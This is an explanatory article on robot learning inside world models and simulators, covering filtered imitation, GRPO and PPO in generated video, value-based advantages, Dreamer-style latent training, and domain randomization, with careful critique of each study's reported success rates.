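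These scores overstate how often the robot finished a task. Picking up the bottle earned half the points for pouring, and bringing the lighter to the candle earned full marks for lighting it. Each policy also had only ten trials per task. Still, the robot's recordings contained no pouring or ironing, so the generator must have drawn on the ordinary video from its earlier training.

This method takes a lot of computing. Generating 240,000 recordings for RoboCasa, a benchmark of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 GPU-minutes per recording. A policy trained only on these recordings scored 20.6 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for one trained on 720 human demonstrations. Adding the recordings to 7,200 human demonstrations raised the score from 49.6 to 57.6 percent.

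### Keeping the policy's own successes

Ctrl-World predicts images from robot actions, so a policy can make its own demonstrations inside it. The policy chooses the actions, so they don't have to be inferred from the images. Guo and colleagues ran the policy pi-0.5 in Ctrl-World on objects and instructions that the policy handled badly, such as "Pick the object on the top-right side and place it in the box".

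The policy tended to reach for the same object every time, so Guo and colleagues varied its behaviour by having a language model reword the instructions or by moving the imagined arm to a random starting position. They generated 400 rollouts per task, and people watched these and kept 25 to 50 successes. They then trained the policy on the successes, paired with the original instruction.

On the real robot, the average success rate rose from 38.7 to 83.4 percent without any new real demonstrations. Success at following spatial instructions rose most, from 29 to 88 percent. The success rate rose from 58 to 80 percent for folding a towel in a stated direction, and from 25 to 75 percent for handling two unfamiliar objects, a glove and a stapler.

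Much of this gain probably came from the policy learning to connect instructions to movements it could already make. Pi-0.5 could already pick things up and put them in boxes, and the selected rollouts taught it which object the instruction meant. Guo and colleagues say they don't expect the world model to be accurate enough to improve physical skill on familiar instructions.

### Improving the policy and the model in turn

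*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this limit by training Ctrl-World on the policy's mistakes. It used five tasks with difficult contact: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. The starting policy was pi-0.5, fine-tuned on 25 human demonstrations per task.

Each round began with 50 real rollouts per task. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the world model on these rollouts, including the failures, and mixed in its original training data to prevent overfitting. The policy then attempted each task 500 times inside the updated model. A reward model, which they had fine-tuned on the first round's results, identified the successes, and the policy trained on the real and imagined successes together. Guo and colleagues ran two rounds and tested the policy 50 times per task.

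The average success rate rose from 46.0 to 86.8 percent, a gain of 40.8 points, although the paper's abstract gives 39.2. A policy trained only on the successful real rollouts reached 75.2 percent, so most of the gain didn't require a world model. The imagined rollouts added the other 11.6 points. With 250 trials behind each average, that difference is more than three standard errors, which is much stronger evidence than the ten-trial comparisons provide. The trials don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

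The imagined rollouts also saved robot time. After one round, VLAW reached 74.4 percent success, about the same as the real-only method after two rounds with twice as many real rollouts. The drawing task gained most from the imagined rollouts, with success rates of 22 percent for the base policy, 56 percent for the real-only method and 78 percent for VLAW. On that task, halving the number of imagined rollouts or leaving out the successful real rollouts made the policy worse.

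### False successes and the limits of copying

The real failures improved the world model's training data as well as the policy's. Guo and colleagues used Ctrl-World to replay the actions from 50 recorded interactions, 20 of which had failed in reality. A version fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After training on the policy's rollouts too, it showed only one failure as a success, but it showed 4 of the 30 real successes as failures, up from 2.

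In filtered imitation, a false failure does less harm than a false success, because it only wastes a rollout, while a false success enters the training set as an example to copy. The reward model that judges the rollouts can also add false successes. In a check of 40 rollouts that people had labelled, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures when asked for a plain yes or no, so about a third of the rollouts it accepted were failures.

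The proportion gets worse on hard tasks. If a fraction $p$ of rollouts succeed, and the judge accepts a fraction $s$ of successes and $f$ of failures, then the fraction of accepted rollouts that are really failures is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

The base policy succeeded at drawing 22 percent of the time. At that success rate, and with this judge's error rates, about 70 percent of the accepted rollouts would be failures. Guo and colleagues greatly reduced the false successes by accepting a rollout only when the reward model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. But a strict judge can't catch the world model's errors. If the video shows a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss, the judge labels the video correctly and the policy still learns the wrong action.

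Even with perfect filtering, the policy can learn only from behaviour that a person or another system has produced. If an operator gives the demonstrations by remote control, the policy learns from that operator's skill, including any clumsiness caused by working through a generated image. Operators seldom demonstrate recovery from mistakes, and TACO, a method described in *VeriTouch*, supplies those examples. It takes moments in real rollouts when the robot was close to failing and generates short clips that correct the problem.

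When the policy makes its own demonstrations, training only on the successful ones can make occasional successes regular. In one VLAW example, the real robot failed to grasp a scoop, but some of 15 imagined rollouts from the same starting image succeeded. Filtered imitation gives failed rollouts a weight of zero, so that image would have contributed nothing to training if all 15 had failed. Reinforcement learning can also use the failures, and Sharma and colleagues compared the two methods directly.

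## Reinforcement learning inside a world model

Reinforcement learning makes the actions in a failed rollout less likely. Sharma and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting policy in the same world model, one with reinforcement learning and one with filtered imitation, then tested both on a physical robot arm.

### One update, step by step

Training begins with one real camera image and an instruction, such as "put carrot on plate". The policy outputs five actions, the world model predicts the images that follow, and the policy uses the latest predicted image to choose its next five actions. A rollout ends after at most 40 actions, or eight seconds at the robot's five commands per second.

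The program runs eight rollouts from the same image and instruction. They differ because the program samples each action from probabilities that the policy outputs. The policy's usual output layer gives a single action without probabilities, so Sharma and colleagues replaced it. They also set the sampling temperature to 1.6, which makes unlikely actions more common and the rollouts more varied.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, then scores each rollout from a selection of its frames, giving a reward of 1 if the robot completed the instruction and 0 otherwise. The prompt includes a warning that the video comes from a prediction model and may contain artifacts.

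A success means little on a task where the policy nearly always succeeds, and a lot where it nearly always fails. The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore compares each rollout with the others in its group. For $K$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, it computes the mean $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ and an advantage $\hat{A}_k$ for each rollout:

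$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\mu)^2}, \qquad \hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose two of the eight rollouts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.463, so each success has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.463 = +1.62$ and each failure has $(0-0.25)/0.463 = -0.54$. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage is +2.47 and each failure's is −0.35.

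Every action in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If the arm approaches the carrot perfectly and then drops it, training penalizes the good approach along with the drop. Only averaging over many rollouts can separate the useful actions from the rest.

The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. If $\rho$ is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, training maximises the average of

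$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

Clipping removes any incentive to make an action from a successful rollout more than 28 percent more likely in one update, or an action from a failed rollout more than 20 percent less likely. This keeps a few lucky or unlucky rollouts from changing the policy too much at once, and the wider upper limit gives rare actions more room to become common.

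If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the program discards the group, so the starting policy has to succeed sometimes. About half of all groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 8 percent, but only one in 13 does when the rate is 1 percent.

The full training run took one to two days on four data-centre GPUs. The world model was the main bottleneck until Sharma and colleagues changed it to reuse its computations on earlier frames, which made rollouts about ten times faster.

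### Results on the physical robot

The training set had 17 tasks, such as flipping a pot upright and stacking cups. The physical test used four other tasks. Sharma and colleagues ran ten trials per task and repeated the set five times to estimate the standard error. The table shows success rates in percent, with standard errors. "Imitation" is the starting policy, and "filtered imitation" is that policy after further training on its successful imagined rollouts. SIMPLER is a physics simulator with hand-built copies of the robot and its scenes.

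| Task | Imitation | Filtered imitation | Reinforcement learning in SIMPLER | Reinforcement learning in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 34 ± 7 | 58 ± 4 |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6 | 60 ± 8 | 74 ± 5 | 62 ± 6 |
| Eggplant into blue sink | 4 ± 4 | 10 ± 3 | 32 ± 10 | 72 ± 10 |
| Eggplant into yellow basket | 8 ± 4 | 17 ± 17 | 40 ± 10 | 78 ± 2 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the success rate was about 29 percent for both kinds of imitation, 45 percent for SIMPLER and 68 percent for the world model. The 18-fold improvement over imitation reported in the paper's abstract comes from the blue sink, where success rose from 4 to 72 percent. The standard error of the 4 percent baseline is also 4 percentage points, and if the true rate were 8 percent, the improvement would be ninefold. The gain of 68 percentage points is a more stable measure. There was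 no gain on closing the drawer.

The comparison with filtered imitation is fairly clean because both methods used the same world model and the same number of imagined steps. But reinforcement learning kept generating new rollouts as the policy improved, whereas filtered imitation used one batch from the starting policy. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of learning from failures from that of training on new rollouts. Filtered imitation did much better in VLAW, after real rollouts had corrected the world model. One of the filtered-imitation scores here, 17 percent, is also questionable because 50 trials can't produce it. Five successes in 30 trials would fit, with all five in the same set of ten.

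The policy trained in the world model outperformed the one trained in SIMPLER on three tasks by 24 to 40 points, or roughly three to four standard errors each. The SIMPLER policy did better on closing the drawer, by 12 points or about one and a half standard errors. It had trained in digital copies of all four test scenes, which should have given it an advantage.

The two runs also used different rewards. In SIMPLER, the starting policy rarely completed any task except closing the drawer, so a reward of 0 or 1 would have given most groups of attempts no differences to compare. Sharma and colleagues summed a reward of 1 for success and 0.1 at each step for each of five conditions, such as grasping or lifting the object. Such a reward can encourage the wrong behaviour, since an arm that holds an eggplant in the air for three steps could collect 1.5 points, more than the 1 point for putting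 it in the basket. The SIMPLER policy also trained on seven tasks instead of 17. The world-model method as a whole worked better on this robot, but some of its lead may come from the reward and the choice of tasks.

A second group found a gain of similar size. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four physical tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 percent. The VLA pi-0.5 scored 61.4 percent.

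### Practising in the scene where the robot will work

A rollout needs only one image to start, so the policy can be trained in the scene where it will work. Sharma and colleagues took the first camera image and the instruction from each of the four test tasks and continued training from them, without any new robot data. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62 to 100 percent, though even if the policy succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials, the true rate could still be as low as 93 percent. The policy generally got worse on the other tasks, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to overfitting to this one task. That loss could be acceptable for a robot that does one job in one place, but not for a household robot.

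They also updated the world model by fine-tuning it on about 100 real rollouts for each of the four tasks, then trained the policy again. Success at closing the drawer reached 95 percent, no higher than with practice from the test images, which needed no real rollouts. Real rollouts might matter more on the eggplant tasks, where the outcome depends on the grasp.

In separate experiments, Sharma and colleagues made the training more varied by using an image editor to add irrelevant objects to a tenth of the starting images, writing four new instructions for existing scenes, and adding five more tasks. They measured the gains only inside the world model, where imitation alone scored 58 percent and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 74 percent. Adding irrelevant objects raised the score to 78 percent, and the new instructions and the extra tasks each raised it to 81 percent.

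The improvement from 74 to 78 percent is only about one standard error. A more basic problem is that the policies were trained and tested in the same world model, so a policy that learned a grasp that works only in the model would still score higher. The physical tests show that the basic method transfers to the robot, but they didn't include these additions.

### Rewarding progress on long tasks

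A 40-step rollout is long enough to put an eggplant in a basket. Packing a backpack takes much longer, and few video models stay accurate for that long. If the only reward comes at the end, the world model has to predict the whole task before the policy can learn anything. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by predicting a short stretch of the task and estimating whether it brought the task closer to completion.

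RISE uses two networks. A dynamics model takes recent images from several cameras and a proposed sequence of actions, and generates the images that should follow. It produces 25 time steps in under two seconds, whereas NVIDIA's Cosmos needs more than ten minutes. A value model, which starts as a copy of pi-0.5, then rates each image according to how promising the situation looks. The advantage of an action sequence $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the average value of the $H$ predicted images minus the value of the current one:

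$$A(o_t, \mathbf{a}_t) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat{o}_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

If the current image scores 0.40 and the predicted images average 0.46, the advantage is +0.06. If the zip slips in the prediction and the average is 0.35, the advantage is −0.05.

The value model learns to estimate how far through a demonstration each image comes, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This gives a useful score at every moment but tends to miss small mistakes, so Yang and colleagues added temporal-difference learning on successful and failed rollouts. The last image of a rollout has a value of +1 after a success and −1 after a failure. The model learns to match the value of each earlier image to the discounted value of the next, so a failure also lowers the value of the images that led up to it.

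Unlike GRPO, RISE gives the policy an advantage label as an extra input and trains it to reproduce each imagined action when given that action's label. In use, the policy always receives the highest label. This method lets the policy learn what poor actions look like without becoming more likely to choose them. Each imagined run starts from a real recorded image and covers at most two action sequences, because prediction errors would build up over a longer run.

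Yang and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot that had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor, put clothes in a backpack and zip it up, and close a box with a cup inside. The table gives success rates in percent. RECAP also trains with advantage labels, and here it used the same recorded data but no world model.

| Method | Brick sorting | Backpack | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5, imitation only | 35 | 30 | 35 |
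| pi-0.5 with human corrections | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| pi-0.5 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| RECAP | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| RISE | 85 | 85 | 95 |

Every rate is a multiple of five percent, which is consistent with 20 trials per task. If there were 20, RISE's lead over RECAP is between 2.5 and 3.3 standard errors on each task, which is good evidence of a real improvement, though its size is uncertain. In a separate set of tests, the same full method sorted the bricks in 70 percent of trials instead of 85, a difference of three trials in 20.

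Those separate tests also show which parts of the method mattered. Without imagined data, the policy sorted the bricks 35 percent of the time. Adding imagined actions at recorded starting points raised this to 40 percent, and letting the policy continue from imagined images raised it to 70 percent. Most of the benefit came from practice in situations missing from the recordings. When Yang and colleagues skipped the dynamics model's pretraining on large robot datasets, success fell to 15 percent. Without temporal-difference learning in the value model, success fell to 35 percent.

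The policy still needed real data during training. Among the mixtures tested, success was highest, at 50 percent, when recorded data made up 60 percent of each batch. It was 5 percent when recorded data made up 10 percent of the batch, and 30 percent when it made up 90 percent. Yang and colleagues say the mixture needs tuning, which takes more physical trials. The method also requires a lot of computing power. Pretraining the dynamics model took 16 data-centre GPUs about a week, and adapting it to the tasks took eight GPUs another three days.

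### Learning in a compact model

Dreamer, an older family of algorithms, avoids most of this computation by not generating images during policy training. The world model predicts latent states instead, and a separate network predicts the reward from each one. The policy also chooses actions from the latent states, so one GPU can run about 16,000 imagined rollouts in parallel.

Each rollout lasts only 16 steps. To account for what happens later, Dreamer trains another network, called the critic, to predict the total future reward from any latent state. It combines the critic's predictions $v$ with the imagined rewards $r$ by working backwards from the last step:

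$$V_t = r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}\right], \qquad V_H = v(s_H)$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on imagined rewards further ahead instead of the critic's prediction for the next state. The policy learns to choose actions that raise $V_t$. Policy training does not update the world model, because it could then raise the predicted reward by making the model overestimate rewards instead of improving the policy.

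*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran this algorithm on four physical robots without a simulator or demonstrations. Each robot kept moving while a separate process trained the world model on its latest experience and the policy on imagined rollouts. A four-legged Unitree A1 started on its back. It learned to roll over in five minutes, to stand 20 minutes later and to walk after about an hour. At 20 commands per second, that hour amounted to about 72,000 actions. Soft Actor-Critic, which learns without a world model, learned only to roll over in the same time.

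Wu and colleagues then pushed the robot with a large pole. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get up after hard ones. The walking result comes from a single training run, so it shows that an hour can be enough but not how often.

The experiment with a UR5 robot arm had a much sparser reward. The arm had to move balls between two bins using camera images. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball and 10 for dropping it in the other bin, and lost 1 for dropping it back in the same bin. Learning was slow for the first two hours, but within eight hours the arm was moving 2.5 balls per minute. Two algorithms without a world model learned only to grasp a ball and drop it straight back.

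In these experiments, imagined practice reduced the number of physical attempts needed but didn't eliminate them. The robots still had to fall over and miss balls so the world model could learn from those mistakes. Such mistakes are acceptable for a small robot like the A1 but riskier for a heavy one.

### Longer imagined rollouts for walking robots

Li and colleagues moved all this trial and error into software. Their Robotic World Model is the compact model of the ANYmal D described earlier, and they also trained a version for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The policy practises for 100 imagined steps at a time instead of Dreamer's 16. It learns with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which uses the same kind of clipped update as GRPO but gets its baseline from a critic instead of a group of rollouts. A fixed formula calculates the reward from the predicted state, so no learned judge is necessary.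 It rewards the robot for moving at the commanded speed and penalises things like high torque and knees touching the ground.

The G1 policy also transferred zero-shot, and both robots stayed upright after unexpected impacts. On the physical ANYmal D, this method had a tracking score of 0.90 ± 0.04, compared with 0.90 ± 0.03 for conventional training. The world model learned from 6 million simulated steps, while conventional training used 250 million. Despite the equal scores, Li and colleagues say their method still falls short of well-tuned training in an accurate simulator.

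The world model's training data also came from a physics simulator. Li and colleagues first trained the model on simulated walking under varied conditions, then kept updating it with data from one simulated robot while the policy learned. The result on the physical robot therefore shows that a policy can still work after two transfers, from the learned model to the simulator's physics and from there to the robot. It doesn't show that a world model can replace the simulator, because the simulator supplied the model's training data.

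Training stayed in simulation for safety reasons. Early in training, the model predicted higher rewards than the true ones because the policy had found small errors in the model that made risky movements look good. These movements caused more than 20 failures in an average run. In the simulator, the failures helped correct the model, but on a real ANYmal they could have broken the robot.

The method is also sensitive to small changes in the world model. After Singh fine-tuned the published ANYmal D model for just 20 steps at the original learning rate, policies trained in it no longer walked. The world models that Singh trained from scratch also produced policies that fell or stood still, but those models had far less data. The main training set had about 8,000 steps of recorded walking, or 0.13 percent of what the published model had.

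### A large model for trajectories, a small one for gradients

GRPO and PPO treat the world model as a black box, trying actions and reinforcing those that scored well. If the world model is a neural network, a first-order method can instead calculate how a slight change in each action would have changed the reward. This provides more information per rollout, so training needs fewer rollouts.

The calculation follows the chain rule. Let $f$ be the dynamics, which turn state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ into the next state, and let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters. The effect of $\theta$ on the next state is

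$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}$$

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier actions, and the second adds the effect of the current one. Repeating this for every step links the policy's parameters to the reward, but it requires the derivatives of $f$ each time. Computing them for a large video model takes a lot of time and memory. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) reports 1.5 seconds and 45.6 gigabytes of memory for one imagined robot over 16 steps. Its training runs 128 robots at once, which would take 128 top-end GPUs for this computation alone.

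They avoid the problem by using two models. A large "global" model generates the images of the rollout. A small "local" model, of the kind Dreamer uses, compresses each image into its own latent state and supplies the derivatives in that latent space. Because the local model gets a new image from the global model at every step, it doesn't have to predict a long rollout, only estimate how a small change in the action would affect the next moment. Training also keeps updating it on the policy's latest rollouts. The gradient calculation for all 128 robots then takes 59 milliseconds and 3.6 gigabytes on one GPU.

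These gradients are approximate. On the humanoid task, Amigo and colleagues compared the gradients' direction with that of gradients taken through the large model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The coupled method scored 0.52, compared with 0.35 when the small model was also used for the rollouts and 0.08 for the small model before its updates during training.

The policies started from scratch and learned entirely inside the world models. Amigo and colleagues then ran them zero-shot on three robots, with ten trials per method and task:

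- **Push-T:** a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a set position and angle. The global model has 4 million parameters and learned from 4 hours of play.
- **Push Cube:** a four-legged Unitree Go2 uses its body to push a cube into a football goal, guided by its own camera. The global model has 1 billion parameters and learned from 12 hours of data.
- **Grasp and lift:** a Unitree G1 humanoid takes a box by its soft handle and lifts it off a table. The global model has 1.4 billion parameters and learned from 20.9 hours of data.

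| Successes in 10 physical trials | Push-T | Push Cube | Grasp and lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled models | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| PPO in the large model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Small model only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation (ACT) | not tested | 6 | 7 |

Even with only ten trials, the difference from PPO is clear on Push-T and the humanoid task. PPO also trained on more imagined steps, with 48 million on Push-T and 25 million on each of the other tasks, compared with 4 million for the coupled method. Training with the small model alone failed, which shows that the policy needs accurate images to practise on, even though it can learn from rough gradients.

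The comparison with imitation is less clear. On the humanoid task, the two methods differ by a single trial. On Push Cube, imitation never got the cube fully into the goal, so Amigo and colleagues counted an imitation trial as a success if the cube came close. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the robot to push the cube all the way in.

Li and colleagues had also tried a first-order method, but it failed to produce a usable walking policy. They blamed the sudden changes in force when a foot hits the ground, which make the gradients unreliable. The Go2 and G1 policies mostly avoid this problem because they send higher-level commands, such as a walking speed or a target arm position, to a separate controller that handles balance and footsteps. Amigo and colleagues' success on these robots is therefore weak evidence that first-order methods can teach walking itself.

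Training the humanoid policy also required repeated corrections to its world model. Early policies learned movements that, in the world model, made the box jump into the robot's hand or slide toward it with nothing touching it. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot and added recordings of the results to the world model's training data. Seven rounds of this account for 4.4 of the 20.9 hours. The final policy was not trained on the real robot, but its world model had been corrected with recordings of earlier policies failing on it.

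## Generated scenes run by a physics engine

A hybrid approach uses a generative model to build the scene and a physics engine to simulate the motion, so nobody has to build the scene by hand. The physics engine moves an object only when a force acts on it, whereas in Amigo and colleagues' world model, a box could jump into the robot's hand with nothing touching it.

*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made 100 scenes this way. Given an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder", GPT-4o listed objects with their roles and relations, such as "on" and "in". EmbodiedGen, a text-to-3D generator, turned the list into a scene, and GPT-4o screened out implausible results. ManiSkill 3, a physics simulator that runs many scenes in parallel, computed the motion. The simulator stores every object's position, so a simple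 rule could check whether a rollout had succeeded.

Choi and colleagues started from the VLA pi-0, trained on BridgeData V2, and used a version of PPO to teach it to place one named object on another. Training took five days on eight GPUs. They tested the policy from before and after this training in 12 real scenes, with ten trials per scene. Success rose from 21.7 to 75 percent, a gain of almost ten standard errors. Bad grasps, drops and other execution errors fell from 66.7 to 18.3 percent of trials. The physical test didn't include a policy trained in hand-built scenes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the generated scenes and how much from reinforcement learning.

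Tests in simulation partly fill that gap. Policies trained in three generated scenes succeeded 50 percent of the time on 25 scenes with objects from a different generator, compared with 38 percent for a policy trained in three hand-built scenes. Training in more scenes also improved performance in new ones. Policies trained in a single scene succeeded 94 percent of the time there but only 53 percent in new scenes. With 50 training scenes, they succeeded 81 percent of the time in those scenes and 78 percent in new ones. Doubling the number to 100 added little, perhaps because total computation stayed fixed and the policies practiced less in each scene.

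### From a real place to a simulator and back

Real-to-sim-to-real starts from the place where the robot will work, whereas Choi and colleagues' scenes don't copy any real place. Engineers photograph or film the robot's workplace, and software rebuilds its geometry and appearance. One common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as small coloured blobs like those in the 3D World Simulator. The blobs have no solid surfaces, so the physics engine also needs a solid shape for each object, with the mug separate from the table so that the robot can lift it.

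Images don't show mass or friction. Engineers estimate these through system identification, which means adjusting the simulator's parameters $\xi$ until the simulated motion matches a recording of the real one under the same actions:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \left\lVert q_t^{\text{real}} - q_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $q_t$ is the measured position of a joint or object at step $t$. Suppose a mug leaves the gripper at 0.5 metres per second and slides 5 centimetres before stopping. Friction decelerates it at $\mu g$, so the friction coefficient $\mu$ is $0.5^2 / (2 \times 9.81 \times 0.05)$, or about 0.25. The mug's mass cancels out, so finding the mass takes a separate measurement, such as weighing the mug.

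Engineers then vary the scene, train a policy in the variations and run it on the robot. *GASE* (2026), for example, automates the reconstruction with Gaussian splatting. Its policies trained on 50 simulated samples succeeded in more than 60 percent of real manipulation trials, within 10 percent of policies trained on 50 real samples. In its navigation tests, robots did better in reality than in simulation because the simulator treated collisions more strictly.

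A training scene doesn't always have to copy a real place exactly. World Labs describes "digital cousins", physically plausible scenes that resemble a place without replicating it. An exact copy makes sense for a robot that will stay at one workstation, but a robot that has to work in many kitchens needs varied scenes more.

### Training across many simulators

Measurements always leave some error. Domain randomization deals with this by training one policy across many simulators with different settings. At the start of each rollout, the program draws a new set of parameters $\xi$, such as friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and camera position, from a distribution $p(\xi)$. The policy learns to maximise its average return over that distribution:

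$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ J_{\xi}(\pi) \right]$$

$J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's value in the simulator with settings $\xi$.

None of these simulators has to be exact. To lift a 300-gram mug between two fingers, a robot must press with each finger at a force of at least $mg/2\mu$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. That is 2.5 newtons if $\mu$ is 0.6 and 4.9 newtons if it is 0.3. A policy trained only at 0.6 could learn to press with 2.5 newtons and drop a slightly more slippery mug. A policy trained on coefficients from 0.3 to 0.6 would learn to press with about 5 newtons, which works for any mug in that range, so nobody needs to know the true friction.

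A policy with memory can also adapt during the rollout, for example by gripping the mug lightly and pressing harder if it slips. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, show mathematically why memory matters. They assume that one of the simulators matches reality and that the robot can always get from any state to any other in a limited time. Under some further conditions, a policy with memory that maximises $J_{\text{DR}}$ falls short of the best possible real-world policy by an amount that grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps. The average shortfall per step therefore shrinks as the task gets longer. If the robot can make irreversible mistakes, such as smashing the mug, the guarantee no longer holds and the total shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$.

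The average can also hide failures. A policy that always succeeds in 90 percent of the settings and always fails in the rest scores 0.9. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) found that a simulated running robot became robust when friction varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, but not when it varied between 0.1 and 0.9. The paper suggests that the policy did well on part of the range at the expense of the rest.

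### From random textures to a robot hand

Domain randomization became well known through a vision experiment. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated images with randomized textures, lights, camera positions and numbers of irrelevant objects. On real images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. A robot using these estimates and ordinary motion-planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. Accuracy dropped sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. Without irrelevant objects in training, the average error in cluttered scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

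OpenAI then applied the idea to control in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), training a five-fingered hand in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target positions, a policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of a possible 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand.

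Automatic domain randomization starts with a single simulator calibrated to the robot. The program repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range expands if the policy does well and shrinks if it does badly. With the same training time as the hand-chosen ranges, this raised the real-world average to 13.3 successes, and a much longer run raised it to 32.

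For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software computed the moves and the policy carried them out. The best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in 2 of 10 trials, and half a scramble in 6 of 10. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy completed half a scramble in two trials but never completed a full one. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

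The policy's memory helped it adapt. In simulated tests, flipping the cube took about 1.6 seconds less after the first few flips. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory partway through, the next flip was slow again.

### The cost of a bad range

If the range is too narrow, it may not include the real robot. If it is too wide, the policy may become overcautious. In the mug example, extending the range down to a friction coefficient of 0.05 would require a grip of 29 newtons, which would crush a paper cup. A wide range can also make the task too hard to learn. Akkaya and colleagues found that training took longer with wider fixed ranges, and they suspect that a hard enough task would become impossible to learn from scratch.

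In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid to walk and write that the randomization range has to balance how widely a policy generalizes against how well it performs. In simulated transfer tests, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that the best range depended on the task and the learning algorithm. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends using system identification to reduce the uncertainty first, then randomizing what remains.

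That advice weakens the claim that domain randomization needs no real data. According to *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019), most successful projects had used real data to choose their ranges. Choi and colleagues, a partial exception, found system identification largely unnecessary because the arm's controller compensated for gravity and reached most target positions accurately in both simulation and reality. A walking robot or a fast-moving hand depends much more on forces than this arm does.

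Randomization also can't produce effects that the simulator can't represent. Cha and colleagues show that changing a simulator's parameters is equivalent to adding torque at the robot's joints, in a pattern that the simulator's equations determine. If those equations leave out a kind of gear friction, no parameter setting will add it. The researchers therefore generated the added torque with small neural networks whose weights they randomized for every rollout.

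### Recent results without real demonstrations

In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a world-action model, a policy that predicts future images together with its actions. The world model is part of the policy, which learns in a physics simulator. They generated about 800 demonstrations for each of four tasks, using automatic motion planning instead of a human operator. They randomized textures, lighting, camera positions and object positions, but list no variation in mass or friction. Training took about three days on 40 data-centre GPUs.

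They then ran the policy zero-shot on a Franka arm. For reference, they tested Diffusion Policy trained on real demonstrations. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials of each task.

| Training data | Lift banana | Lift brick | Open drawer | Strawberry into bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real demonstrations per task | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| 50 real demonstrations per task | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 25% |
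| About 800 simulated demonstrations per task | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 35% |

The result shows that this kind of policy can transfer from simulation, but not that it does so reliably. The policy succeeded in four more of 40 trials than the one trained on 50 real demonstrations, a difference of about one standard error, and the two policies have different architectures. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues call the result early and warn against treating the comparison as controlled.

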